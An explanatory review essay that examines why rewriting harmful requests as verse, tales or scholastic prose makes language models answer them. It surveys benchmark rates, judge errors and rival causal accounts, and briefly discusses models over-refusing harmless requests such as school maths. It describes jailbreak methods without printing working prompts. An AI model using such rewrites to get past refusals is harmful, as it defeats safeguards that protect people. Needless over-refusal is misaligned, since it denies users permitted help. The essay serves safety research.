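# Why stylistic rewrites defeat safety training: testing the rival causal explanations

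## What stylistic rewrites do to refusals, and how the effect is measured

Companies that release large language models normally train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Models that decline such a request in plain prose often answer it after a stylistic rewrite, which changes the request's form (verse, tense, register or tone) but is meant to leave what it asks for unchanged. Researchers have measured this effect repeatedly but still disagree about its cause.

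### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up most of its knowledge this way, including knowledge of sonnets, canon law and chemistry. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question rather than continuing it. Safety training, which also comes after pretraining, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, typically through examples of refusals or ratings that reward them. The two overlap in practice, since a single round of training can reward helpful answers to some requests and refusals of others.

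The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. These lists are its internal activations, and researchers with access to the model can read and alter them. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and takes the most information from those with the largest weights. The weights add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the rest.

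A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Some companies put separate filters around a model, but the model itself does not check requests against a list of banned topics. Training has made certain inputs lead to refusals, and the dispute is largely about which features of the input cause them.

### The size of the effect

The main measurement comes from *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* by Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (April 2026). They took the harmful requests in AILuminate, a safety test set from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles, ranging from folk tale to scholastic theology. They then gave the originals and the rewrites to 31 models and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judges label unsafe. The rate was 3.84% for the originals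 and about 55% for the rewrites.

The total is approximate because the paper gives two values, 55.14% in the results section and 55.75% in the abstract. This is also why the gap appears as 51.3 points in one place and 51.9 in another. The published rates for the 31 models average 55.75%, so the higher figure is probably a plain mean over models and the lower one a share of all answers pooled. A smaller error is that the list of tested models includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has them. These discrepancies don't affect the argument.

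Attack success rates varied widely around the average. By style, they ranged from 36.83% for stream of consciousness to 64.68% for scholastic disputation. Anthropic's models were the most resistant of any provider's, at 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.24%, while several providers were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview). Even Anthropic's rate rose by 14 percentage points from originals to rewrites, roughly a sixfold increase.

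Subject matter made little difference on average. Across the three broad risk groups that Galisai and colleagues used, the rate of unsafe answers ranged only from 54.71% for harmful manipulation to 57.47% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Individual models varied much more by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the weapons rewrites, apparently about 45 of them, but gave unsafe answers to 26.3% of the rewrites about cyber offence, even though both sets used the same five styles. A style's effect on refusals therefore depends on the topic, and an explanation based only on style will have trouble accounting for the lack of unsafe answers to the weapons rewrites.

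Other studies have also found that stylistic rewrites raise attack success. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reported that automatically converting prompts into verse raised attack success across 25 models from about 8% to about 43%. That study and the benchmark both came from the Icaro Lab in Rome, so they are not independent. *Say It Differently* (2025), a separate study of 16 models, found that changes of tone raise attack success.

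No one appears to have published results from the benchmark on models released since. The closest available results are in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), where a single persuasive rewording succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.) Comparing these rates with Anthropic's 16.73% would not show progress, because persuasion is not a literary style and Franco counted a success only when four of five judges agreed. The three rates also don't fall with each release, although Franco changed the attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which makes that comparison less reliable too.

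### Rewrites that change the request

Some of a fifty-point gap could come from the measurement rather than from style. The most obvious possible source of error is the rewrite itself, which may change the meaning it is supposed to keep, so someone has to check it.

Another language model usually does the rewriting, and it may have had safety training of its own. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) warns that such a model tends to refuse or distort the very requests it is supposed to reword. The study therefore fixed every reformulation in advance, sent identical strings to all the models tested, and afterwards checked that the intent had survived in reformulations that needed substantial restructuring. Galisai and colleagues required rewrites to keep the harmful goal and its hazard label unchanged, but they do not report a separate check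 of the finished rewrites.

Drift in meaning can lower the measured success rate, for instance when a rewrite is so obscure that a model cannot recover the request. Drift can also raise the rate. If a rewrite turns a dangerous question into a vague, harmless one, most models will answer it, and a judge may still flag the answer for its alarming vocabulary. If a rewrite turns a vague question into a demand for practical detail, a model that complies will give a more harmful answer than it would have given to the original. In both cases, the extra successes are counted as an effect of style even though they result from a change in the question.

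The benchmark's rewrites also require the model to interpret or analyse a text, and the harmful content arises as it does so. Galisai and colleagues added this task deliberately, to test unfamiliar form and a conflict of aims together, so the 55% reflects both the style and the task. Separating the two would require a plain-prose version of each request with the same interpretive task attached, which the benchmark does not include.

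Another problem is that some of the original prompts may not be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected a test set from earlier jailbreak research and found that many of its "harmful" prompts were not clearly harmful. Of ten prompts about political activity, one clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break, seven were borderline and two were fine. A low rate on originals, like the benchmark's 3.84%, makes this less of a concern, though not for every category. The benchmark's highest rate on rewrites, 68.99%, was for election advice, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm.

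### Judges that disagree

Nobody reads tens of thousands of answers by hand, so a judge, usually another language model, labels each one safe or unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues write down what this does to the result. Let a be the true share of unsafe answers, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measurement is then

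measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that the judges catch 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. A measured rate of 55.14% would then mean a true rate of about 47%. The true rate on rewrites could be as low as 3.84% only if the judges wrongly flagged more than half of all safe answers.

On the original prompts, the judges flagged under 4% of answers in total, so they can't have wrongly flagged more than that. They may well make more mistakes on the rewrites, because the answers look different. A model that refuses a plain request usually says so in a sentence or two, which is easy to label. Its answer to a rewrite may be a long commentary that paraphrases a harmful text without adding anything useful to it. Equal error rates in both conditions would distort the comparison only to a limited extent, but any difference between them would directly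 change the measured gap.

The benchmark's design tends to over-count unsafe answers. Three open models voted on whether each answer was safe, and humans reviewed the answers where the vote was unclear. The judges were instructed to mark doubtful answers unsafe, and the published judging prompt includes the answer but not the request. All three judge models were also among the 31 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written the rewrites.

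Judges' error rates depend heavily on which answers they see. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judging methods on the same human-labelled answers. The best wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attempts in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. The weakest did noticeably worse on the dataset that left out plain refusals, where about a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures by the human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels, which cover only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. On those answers, four other widely used judges did little better than chance.

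These findings are compatible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately discarded the easy cases, so its figures describe hard cases, not a typical batch of answers. Compliant-looking answers to literary rewrites probably include more of these hard cases than answers to plain requests do. I think most measurement specialists would agree that judge error inflates the benchmark's gap by an unknown amount but is unlikely to have produced all of it.

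The measured success rate of an attack depends on what counts as success as well as on who judges it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) scored the same answers under several rules. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, had an attack success rate of 62.0% when partly harmful answers counted, 39.6% under a simple rule-based check and 8.8% when only clearly harmful answers counted. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, were 18.4%, 40.8% and 0.4%. Llama therefore looks much safer than Mistral under the first rule but slightly less safe under the second. Newer judges still disagree widely. The five that Franco used, all recent models from different companies, rated between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same flagged answers as harmful.

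### Repeated attempts

Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single try succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ten independent tries all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.89. The increase from 20% to 89% comes entirely from the number of tries, since the model and the prompt stay the same.

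Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. It scored one method on a single answer per request and the other on the best of 392. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison strongly favored the second method.

The formula holds for a single prompt but not for an average across prompts. For a set of requests with an average p of 0.2, the expected success rate after ten tries depends on how p varies between requests. It reaches 89% if every request has p = 0.2, and just under 50% if half have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0. If a fifth always succeed and the rest never do, it stays at 20%. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore models repeated attempts with a separate probability for each prompt. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which can fail. *Say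 It Differently* switched the randomness off, so a second try should mostly reproduce the first.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated samples. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers will, if its errors are independent, flag at least one of ten safe answers about 40% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that relied on drawing many samples had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for such errors.

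This problem largely doesn't affect the benchmark. Its rules exclude iterative refinement, and its success rate is calculated over individual answers, rather than by counting a request as a success if at least one of several rewrites works.

### What a causal explanation has to predict

Even if a good part of the gap is real, the rate alone does not explain it. In December 2025 Federico Pierucci, a co-author of the poetry study, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the group could not yet tell whether verse, rhyme or metaphor was mainly responsible. A poem differs from a plain request in all of these at once, and also in length and vocabulary, so a high rate for poems is consistent with almost any explanation.

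A causal explanation has to predict what happens under an intervention, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. For example, if models answer harmful requests in verse because verse is unfamiliar to their safety training, then adding such requests to that training, with everything else unchanged, should restore refusals in verse. If refusals do not return, that counts against the explanation, however well it fitted the original rates.

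*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) retrained several models to resist jailbreaks and tested them on harmful behaviours that the retraining had not covered. The attack success rate fell from 62.6% to 0.0% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on Gemma-4-E4B-it. These results show that training can change the outcome, but not that a lack of such training was the original cause, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem.

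Researchers can also intervene while the model is answering. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, then copied the attention step's output at a chosen position from the successful attack into the failed one. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. These attacks used strings of odd characters and words, not stylistic rewrites, so the result is little direct evidence about verse. The same method can be applied to stylistic rewrites to show that a particular internal signal controls the outcome, but it cannot show how training gave the signal that control.

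A stylistic rewrite can defeat safety training through causes at two levels. One is the training data, which shaped how the model responds. The other is the internal step that goes differently for a rewrite than for a plain request when the model answers. Both can operate at once. For example, safety training might have contained no verse, and as a result the internal signal for refusal might stay weak whenever a request arrives in verse. Evidence for the weak signal would then not count against the gap in the data.

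Four explanations dominate the literature:

- Distribution shift: rewrites differ from the inputs on which the model learned to refuse.
- Mismatched generalization: the model's ability to understand and answer extends to those inputs, and its refusal behaviour does not.
- Competing objectives: what the model learned to do for users conflicts with what it learned to refuse, and wins.
- Attention dilution: harmful words get too small a share of the model's attention to trigger refusal.

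Distribution shift and mismatched generalization are mainly claims about training, and mismatched generalization assumes distribution shift. Attention dilution is a claim about what happens while the model answers. Competing objectives involves both stages, because the conflict originates in training and affects each answer. The Icaro group's *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the effect of verse mainly to mismatched generalization and that of tales to competing objectives, then adds that both probably operate at once. That may well be right, but it is hard to test until someone predicts how much of the effect should disappear when an experimenter removes one of the two causes.

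## The view that refusal training does not reach unfamiliar wording

The simplest of the four explanations, distribution shift, is that refusals become unreliable when a request is worded unlike those in the safety training, most of which are presumably in plain prose. A model that doesn't refuse might answer, misread the request or produce nonsense, and this explanation doesn't specify which.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a more specific explanation, which they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training, so a model learns many abilities that its safety training never covers. The model can therefore easily understand a request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it.

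### Inputs the model can answer and inputs it refuses

Let H be the set of harmful requests, C the set of inputs that the model can understand and answer, and S the set of inputs on which it reliably refuses. The vulnerable requests are then

(H ∩ C) \ S,

meaning the harmful requests that lie in C but outside S. A harmful request outside C does little damage even if the model doesn't refuse it, because the model has nothing useful to give. S can also contain harmless requests, which is over-refusal, and inputs that the model doesn't understand at all.

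The same idea works with rates. Let u be the share of harmful requests that a model understands, and r the share of those that it refuses. Ignoring judge errors,

attack success rate = u × (1 − r).

Distribution shift implies only that r, the share of understood requests that the model refuses, falls on unfamiliar wording. Mismatched generalization also implies that u, the share of requests the model understands, stays high. Suppose a model understands every plain request and refuses 95% of them, so the success rate is 5%, and a rewrite cuts r to 20%. If the model still understands every request, the success rate rises to 80%. If it understands only 5% of the rewritten requests, the success rate is 4%, and an evaluator who measured only the success rate would conclude that the rewrite had no effect.

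Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, built a formal model along these lines. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what it asks about, and a query, which is the wording around it. A stylistic rewrite changes only the query. Training text contains only some of the sensible pairings of query and concept. Under their assumptions, they prove that safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks by an attacker who varies only the query. But one assumption is that the language model gives meaningful output for any sensible pairing, including pairings it has never seen. This amounts to assuming that the model still understands a request after it is reworded, so the proof can't be evidence that it does.

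### Whether understanding survives

Successful attacks can't separate the two explanations, because a model that gives a usable harmful answer must have understood the request. Failed attacks are the informative cases, but most evaluations count them all as safe, whether the model refused the request or didn't understand it.

Wei and colleagues labeled each response as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear, such as when the model misunderstood the request. They put 32 harmful requests into a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 97% of the plain versions but only 6% of the encoded ones. It answered 3% of the encoded requests and gave unclear responses to the other 91%. Its refusal and competence failed together, which is distribution shift without mismatched generalization. GPT-4, the stronger model, refused 66% of the encoded requests,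 answered 34%, and gave no unclear responses, so its competence survived but its refusal partly failed.

These results are from 2023, and the GPT-4 result does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, because the attack also asked for an encoded answer. In variants without that instruction, GPT-4 answered only 9% or 16% of the requests, compared with 3% in plain prose. Most of its refusals therefore persisted despite the unfamiliar input, and much of the attack's effect depended on the instruction to encode the answer. That instruction may have worked through competing objectives instead.

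Newer models understand far more of these disguised requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured how much accuracy Claude models lost on multiple-choice science questions when the questions came inside one of 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Every model stronger than Haiku 4.5 lost much less accuracy on the jailbreaks without ciphers.

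Zhu and colleagues measured competence rather than refusal, and their jailbreaks used ciphers, role play and similar devices, not literary rewrites. Still, verse and scholastic prose are familiar to a model trained on a large part of the world's text. If the strongest models can answer science questions through a cipher, they can probably follow a request in verse. It is therefore well supported that current large models still understand rewritten requests, but harder to establish that they fail to refuse them because safety training didn't cover the style.

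### Two ways for refusal to be narrow

Refusal could fail on a rewrite because the refusal data does not include that style. If the model was trained on many refusals of prose requests and none of requests in verse, nothing in its training connects verse with refusing. Alternatively, refusal could depend on lexical triggers, words that prompt a refusal because they were common in the harmful requests used in training. A poem about a dangerous substance tends to replace the substance's name with an image, which removes the trigger.

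The two accounts make different predictions:

| Request | If the style is missing from refusal data | If refusal depends on lexical triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Verse that keeps the alarming words | The model often answers | The model refuses |
| Plain prose with the alarming words replaced | The model refuses | The model often answers |

The two explanations also call for different repairs. If the training data lacks a style, developers can add examples of refusing requests in that style, as researchers have tried with the past tense. If refusal depends on trigger words, adding refusals of requests in verse will help only as far as it teaches the model to respond to something other than vocabulary. In that case, removing the harmful words from a plain request should be enough to weaken refusal. Most literary rewrites change style and vocabulary together, so their success rates fit both explanations.

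A style can also be present in the refusal data but too rare to matter. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, use "mismatched generalization" for regions that the safety data miss and "lack of robustness" for regions that the data cover too thinly. The distinction is blurry for verse, because a dozen refused poems in a large dataset might do about as much good as none. It still affects what an auditor should look for, because finding one refused poem in the data wouldn't rule out the missing-style account.

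There is some direct evidence that refusal depends on incidental features of requests. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role play, but also refused a harmless control request in the same frame. The model had apparently learned to refuse the role-play frame itself, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, deliberately produced a similar effect. They took harmful requests from a safety training set and had a language model remove the harmful part of each, leaving a harmless request with much of the original wording. An "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 refused under 4% of these harmless requests before safety training on the harmful versions, and 71% afterward. The training had linked refusal to phrases that merely accompanied the harm, including ordinary ways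 of asking for help.

The same study shows that refusal can also spread far beyond the harmful training examples. When Xue and colleagues combined the refusal examples with a general-purpose set of about 22,000 harmless requests, the model refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless requests built from the stripped training examples, it refused 0.99%. Mathematics problems look nothing like requests for help with crime, so S can't simply be a zone of fixed width around the harmful training examples. Its shape also depends on the harmless examples. Some researchers therefore focus on style associations, which are learned links between a style and harmless requests, rather than on gaps in the refusal data.

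### The charge of circularity

Distribution shift would explain why verse defeats refusal by saying that verse is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This explanation can easily become empty, because its defenders may cite the failed refusals as their evidence that verse is out of distribution. Whether a rewrite counts as out of distribution then depends only on whether it succeeded, so no result could count against the explanation.

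In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, and they separate four kinds of shifted data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A stylistic rewrite seems closest to a transformed distribution, because it alters an existing request. Farquhar and Gal warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

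Some definitions of "out-of-distribution" make this explanation circular. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) defines out-of-distribution inputs by how well models perform on them. That is reasonable for an engineer who has to decide when to trust a system, but it can't explain why the system fails. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that an input can be out-of-distribution without causing an error, and can cause an error without being out-of-distribution. For example, an image classifier can correctly label an image unlike anything in its training data and mislabel one that closely resembles its training images.

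The explanation becomes testable if researchers measure each rewrite's distance from the refusal training data before looking at refusals. If it is right, rewrites close to that data should mostly fail and distant ones should mostly succeed. Outsiders can't make this measurement for most commercial models, because companies rarely publish their safety data. Wei and colleagues could say only that safety training "likely" lacked encoded requests. People often claim that verse is plentiful in pretraining and scarce in safety training, which is plausible, but for closed models it is also an inference.

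Open models allow a better test, in which experimenters set the distance from the original wording without reference to the failures. Xue and colleagues reworded their harmless remainders in three steps, each less similar to the original than the last, and measured how often the trained model refused them. The refusal rate fell from 71.4% for the originals to 70.6%, 64.3% and then 45.4%.

This supports distribution shift in general more than an effect of style. The first of the three steps was the closest to a stylistic rewrite, because it mainly paraphrased the request and kept its content. It lowered refusal by less than one percentage point. The large drop came at the third step, which also removed people, objects and events from the request. All the requests were harmless, so the experiment measured how far unwanted refusal spreads. It did not test whether wanted refusal fades at the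 same rate.

Researchers can also measure distance inside the model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks a similarity score between pairs of prompts during safety training. The higher the score, the more training on one prompt affects the model's response to the other. In a small Qwen model, harmful prompts scored high against harmless prompts that looked harmful, which fits the spread of refusal from one group to the other. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. The comparison used only 25 prompts of each type and no stylistic rewrites, but the same score could be computed between prose refusals and requests in verse to predict which poems the model will refuse.

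There is a good reason to prefer a measure taken inside the model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small models, covering 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs on each. They did this twice per model, changing the order of the safety examples, and tested all 150 results on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models they then correlated the rates at which individual prompts got past refusal:

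| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

If a prompt's distance from the training data depends only on that data, it is the same for two models trained on identical data, so it must predict the same weak points in both. If each model's results combine a part common to all runs and a part specific to its own run, a correlation of 0.811 between runs means that the common part accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between prompts, and the training data alone cannot explain the remaining fifth.

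Four-fifths is still a lot, but distance from the safety data may not be the cause. Some jailbreaks are stronger than others, and some requests are harder to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed those two effects from a subset of the prompts, the difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Their models had at most a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, and the prompts covered many kinds of jailbreak. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for stylistic rewrites of requests to large models.

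### What model size can show

If larger models understand a wider range of wording but their refusal training does not keep up, they should be more vulnerable to rewrites. In the poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues, smaller models often gave unsafe answers to verse less frequently than larger models in the same family (0.60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), though gpt-oss-20b did so more frequently than gpt-oss-120b. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* reports no clear size effect for narrative rewrites, which succeeded 71.8% of the time against large models, 72.3% against mid-sized ones and 66.4% against small ones.

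The poetry result may occur because small models fail to understand the request in a poem. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) similarly found that the small open models of its time resisted elaborate jailbreaks largely because they had a limited ability to follow instructions, although they were more vulnerable than large models to direct harmful requests.

At least for Claude, failure to understand the poems is unlikely to be the whole reason they succeed less often against Haiku 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy under the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. If verse reduced its understanding by a similar share and it otherwise refused as often as Sonnet 4.5, the poems' success rate would fall from Sonnet 4.5's 9.69% to roughly 6.5%, but the measured rate for Haiku 4.5 was 0.60%. The comparison is rough, because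 answering science questions through a cipher is a different task from reading a poem. Still, verse would have to be much harder for Haiku 4.5 than those jailbreaks were to explain the gap.

Small models might also refuse unusual inputs simply because they are unusual, without recognising the harm. The published rates can't show whether this happens, because the judges labelled both refusals and harmless paraphrases of the poem as safe. Giving the same models harmless requests in verse would help. If a model misreads these requests, it has trouble understanding verse, and if it refuses them, it is reacting to the form. If it answers them correctly and refuses only the harmful poems, its safety training does reach verse, and its low attack success rate reflects real safety.

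*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found the opposite size effect within the Llama and Qwen families, where vulnerability falls steeply as models get larger. Parameter count was an unreliable guide across families, with Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral as the exceptions to the trend. Putting a request inside a jailbreak raised the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9 in every model, multiplying the odds by about 5 to 18.

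This affects comparisons between large and small models. Suppose a rewrite multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by ten in two models. A model that initially gives unsafe answers 1% of the time will rise to about 9%, and one that starts at 10% will rise to about 53%. The second increase is more than five times as large in percentage points, even though the effect on the odds is the same. Claims that one size of model is more sensitive to style should therefore account for the starting rate.

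Model size is a poor proxy for how well a model understands a request written as a poem. Models in the same family can also differ in their safety training, so a comparison by size mixes the two effects. A better test would measure understanding directly, using harmless requests in the same style, and then compare refusal rates on harmful requests among models that understand the style equally well.

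### Whether scale will close the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone will not solve the problem, because larger models and more data extend what a model can do without guaranteeing that safety training will generalize as far. Scaling can even make a model more vulnerable, as it did when GPT-4 gained the ability to follow encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. They noted that GPT-4 still couldn't reliably follow instructions in another simple cipher, but that a successor might. In terms of the two sets, C grows with general ability, while S grows with it only if safety training covers more or generalizes further.

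They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode a message can't recognise a harmful request inside it, so a weak model makes a poor guard for a strong one. New abilities can also be combined with old ones to disguise a request, so the number of possible disguises grows much faster than the number of abilities. Covering every disguise in the safety data soon becomes impractical.

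The part of this argument about C has held up well. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models keep more of their competence under nearly every jailbreak tested. The part about S is weaker, because refusal could also generalize better in larger models, even without a guarantee that it will. A model that represents harmful intent more abstractly might recognize it in more styles, even with the same refusal data. Vulnerability falls with model size within the Llama and Qwen families, as one would expect if this happened, but the trend could also reflect better safety training for the larger models.

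Differences between developers point in the same direction. In the benchmark by Galisai and colleagues, the success rate on rewrites was 16.73% for Anthropic's models and above 65% for those of several other providers. Anthropic's models can presumably read the rewrites about as well as the others can, so most of that difference probably comes from refusal. So a model with a large C can still have a low success rate, and "alone" is an essential qualifier in the claim that scale alone won't help.

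Mismatched generalization also does not explain why models carry over their helpful behaviour to unfamiliar styles more readily than their refusals. Instruction tuning, like safety training, uses a limited set of examples, which probably include few requests in ciphers or in the manner of a medieval theologian. Broad pretraining explains why a model can read such requests, but not why it tends to answer them. That tendency could come from the balance between training to help and training to refuse, in which case adding more styles to the refusal data would solve only part of the problem.

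## The view that training to help outweighs training to refuse

Competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues proposed alongside mismatched generalization, could explain why a model tends to answer an unfamiliar harmful request rather than refuse it. Developers train a chat model for several aims at once. Safety training conflicts with instruction tuning whenever a user asks for something harmful, and pretraining can also favour an answer if a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

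On this view, a model refuses a plain harmful request because its safety training outweighs the rest of its training. A stylistic rewrite can change that balance without hiding anything. It may add a task the model has learned to complete, as the literary benchmark's rewrites do by asking it to interpret a text. It may also make the user seem curious, frightened or kind, and models may have learned to be especially helpful to such people.

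Peláez-González and colleagues trace the conflict to the preference data, where some answers are both helpful and harmful, so training has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Unlike mismatched generalization, this conflict can arise even on requests that the safety data cover well. If they are right, more refusal examples would help only by shifting the trade-off, and would probably cause some over-refusal.

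The original evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-4 harmful requests along with rules about wording that made a refusal awkward. GPT-4 answered 25% of these requests, compared with 3% of the plain ones. When they reversed the rules, it answered none. The reversed rules were about as unusual as the originals, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. But the experiment used only 32 requests, and it tested explicit rules rather than a style. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the models were proprietary.

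### The trade-off in reward training

Developers often use reinforcement learning for this stage. The model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was after instruction tuning. The penalty keeps the model's text varied and close to the kind of text the reward model can score reliably.

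Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective and its solution. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference model gives that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the answer probabilities π that maximize

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Now define

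π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when the KL divergence is zero. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

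To see what this means for refusals, suppose that every refusal of a request earns the same reward and so does every compliant answer. Z(x) cancels when we divide one probability by the other, leaving

odds of refusal = reference odds of refusal × exp(gap/β),

where the gap is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model refuses once for every 99 times it complies. A reward gap of 9 in favour of refusal multiplies the odds of refusal by about 8,103, so the trained model refuses 98.8% of the time. A gap of 4 multiplies the odds by only about 55, so the model refuses 35.5% of the time. Refusing still gets a higher reward than complying, but the penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that nearly always complies. With these reference odds, the gap has to exceed about 4.6 before the model refuses more often than it complies.

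### Three ways to the same refusal rate

Suppose the gap is a penalty for harm minus a reward for helping, and that the plain request has a penalty of 12 and a reward of 3, which gives a gap of 9. A rewrite could shrink that gap to 4 in more than one way.

| What the rewrite changes | Harm penalty | Reward for helping | Reference odds of refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 12 | 3 | 1 to 99 | 98.8% |
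| Harm is less apparent | 7 | 3 | 1 to 99 | 35.5% |
| Helping earns more | 12 | 8 | 1 to 99 | 35.5% |
| Refusal is a less likely continuation | 12 | 3 | 1 to about 14,700 | 35.5% |

Only the last two rows involve a stronger pull to comply. When helping earns more, the model can recognise the harm as well as before and still answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that reasoning models often do this. The last row represents the influence of pretraining, which could favour compliance if, for instance, refusals hardly ever follow poems in ordinary text. All three rewrites produce the same refusal rate, so an evaluator who measures only that rate can't tell which one happened.

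With access to the model before and after reward training, researchers can rearrange the formula for π\* to calculate the reward from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use this to define the reward gap between a harmless and a harmful answer. Their measure separates the gap from the reference odds, but it doesn't show whether a smaller gap comes from less recognition of harm or more reward for helping. They also note that the learned reward can fail to generalize to prompts outside the training data. An account based on rewards can therefore include mismatched generalization as one of its causes.

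The formula gives the end point of ideal training, which practical methods only approximate. It also takes the reward for each prompt as given, but for a rewrite that never appeared in training, the effective reward depends on how the model generalizes, which the formula doesn't predict.

### Changing the penalty or the reward

A weaker penalty would make refusals more robust. With β = 0.5 and a gap of 4, the refusal rate in the example rises from 35.5% to 96.8%. But developers can't keep lowering β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that a small β permits more aggressive optimization of the reward, and a model can then exploit the reward model where its scores are unreliable.

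The exponential is never zero, so any harmful answer the reference model can give stays possible after ideal training, however little reward it earns. In 2024, Su and colleagues therefore retrained an open model with a different reference for harmful prompts only. The new reference was the original reference model's answers after a reminder about ethical standards. Across 11 kinds of harmful prompt, including direct requests, average attack success fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on one test set and from 28.40% to 20.89% on another. Helpfulness scores fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

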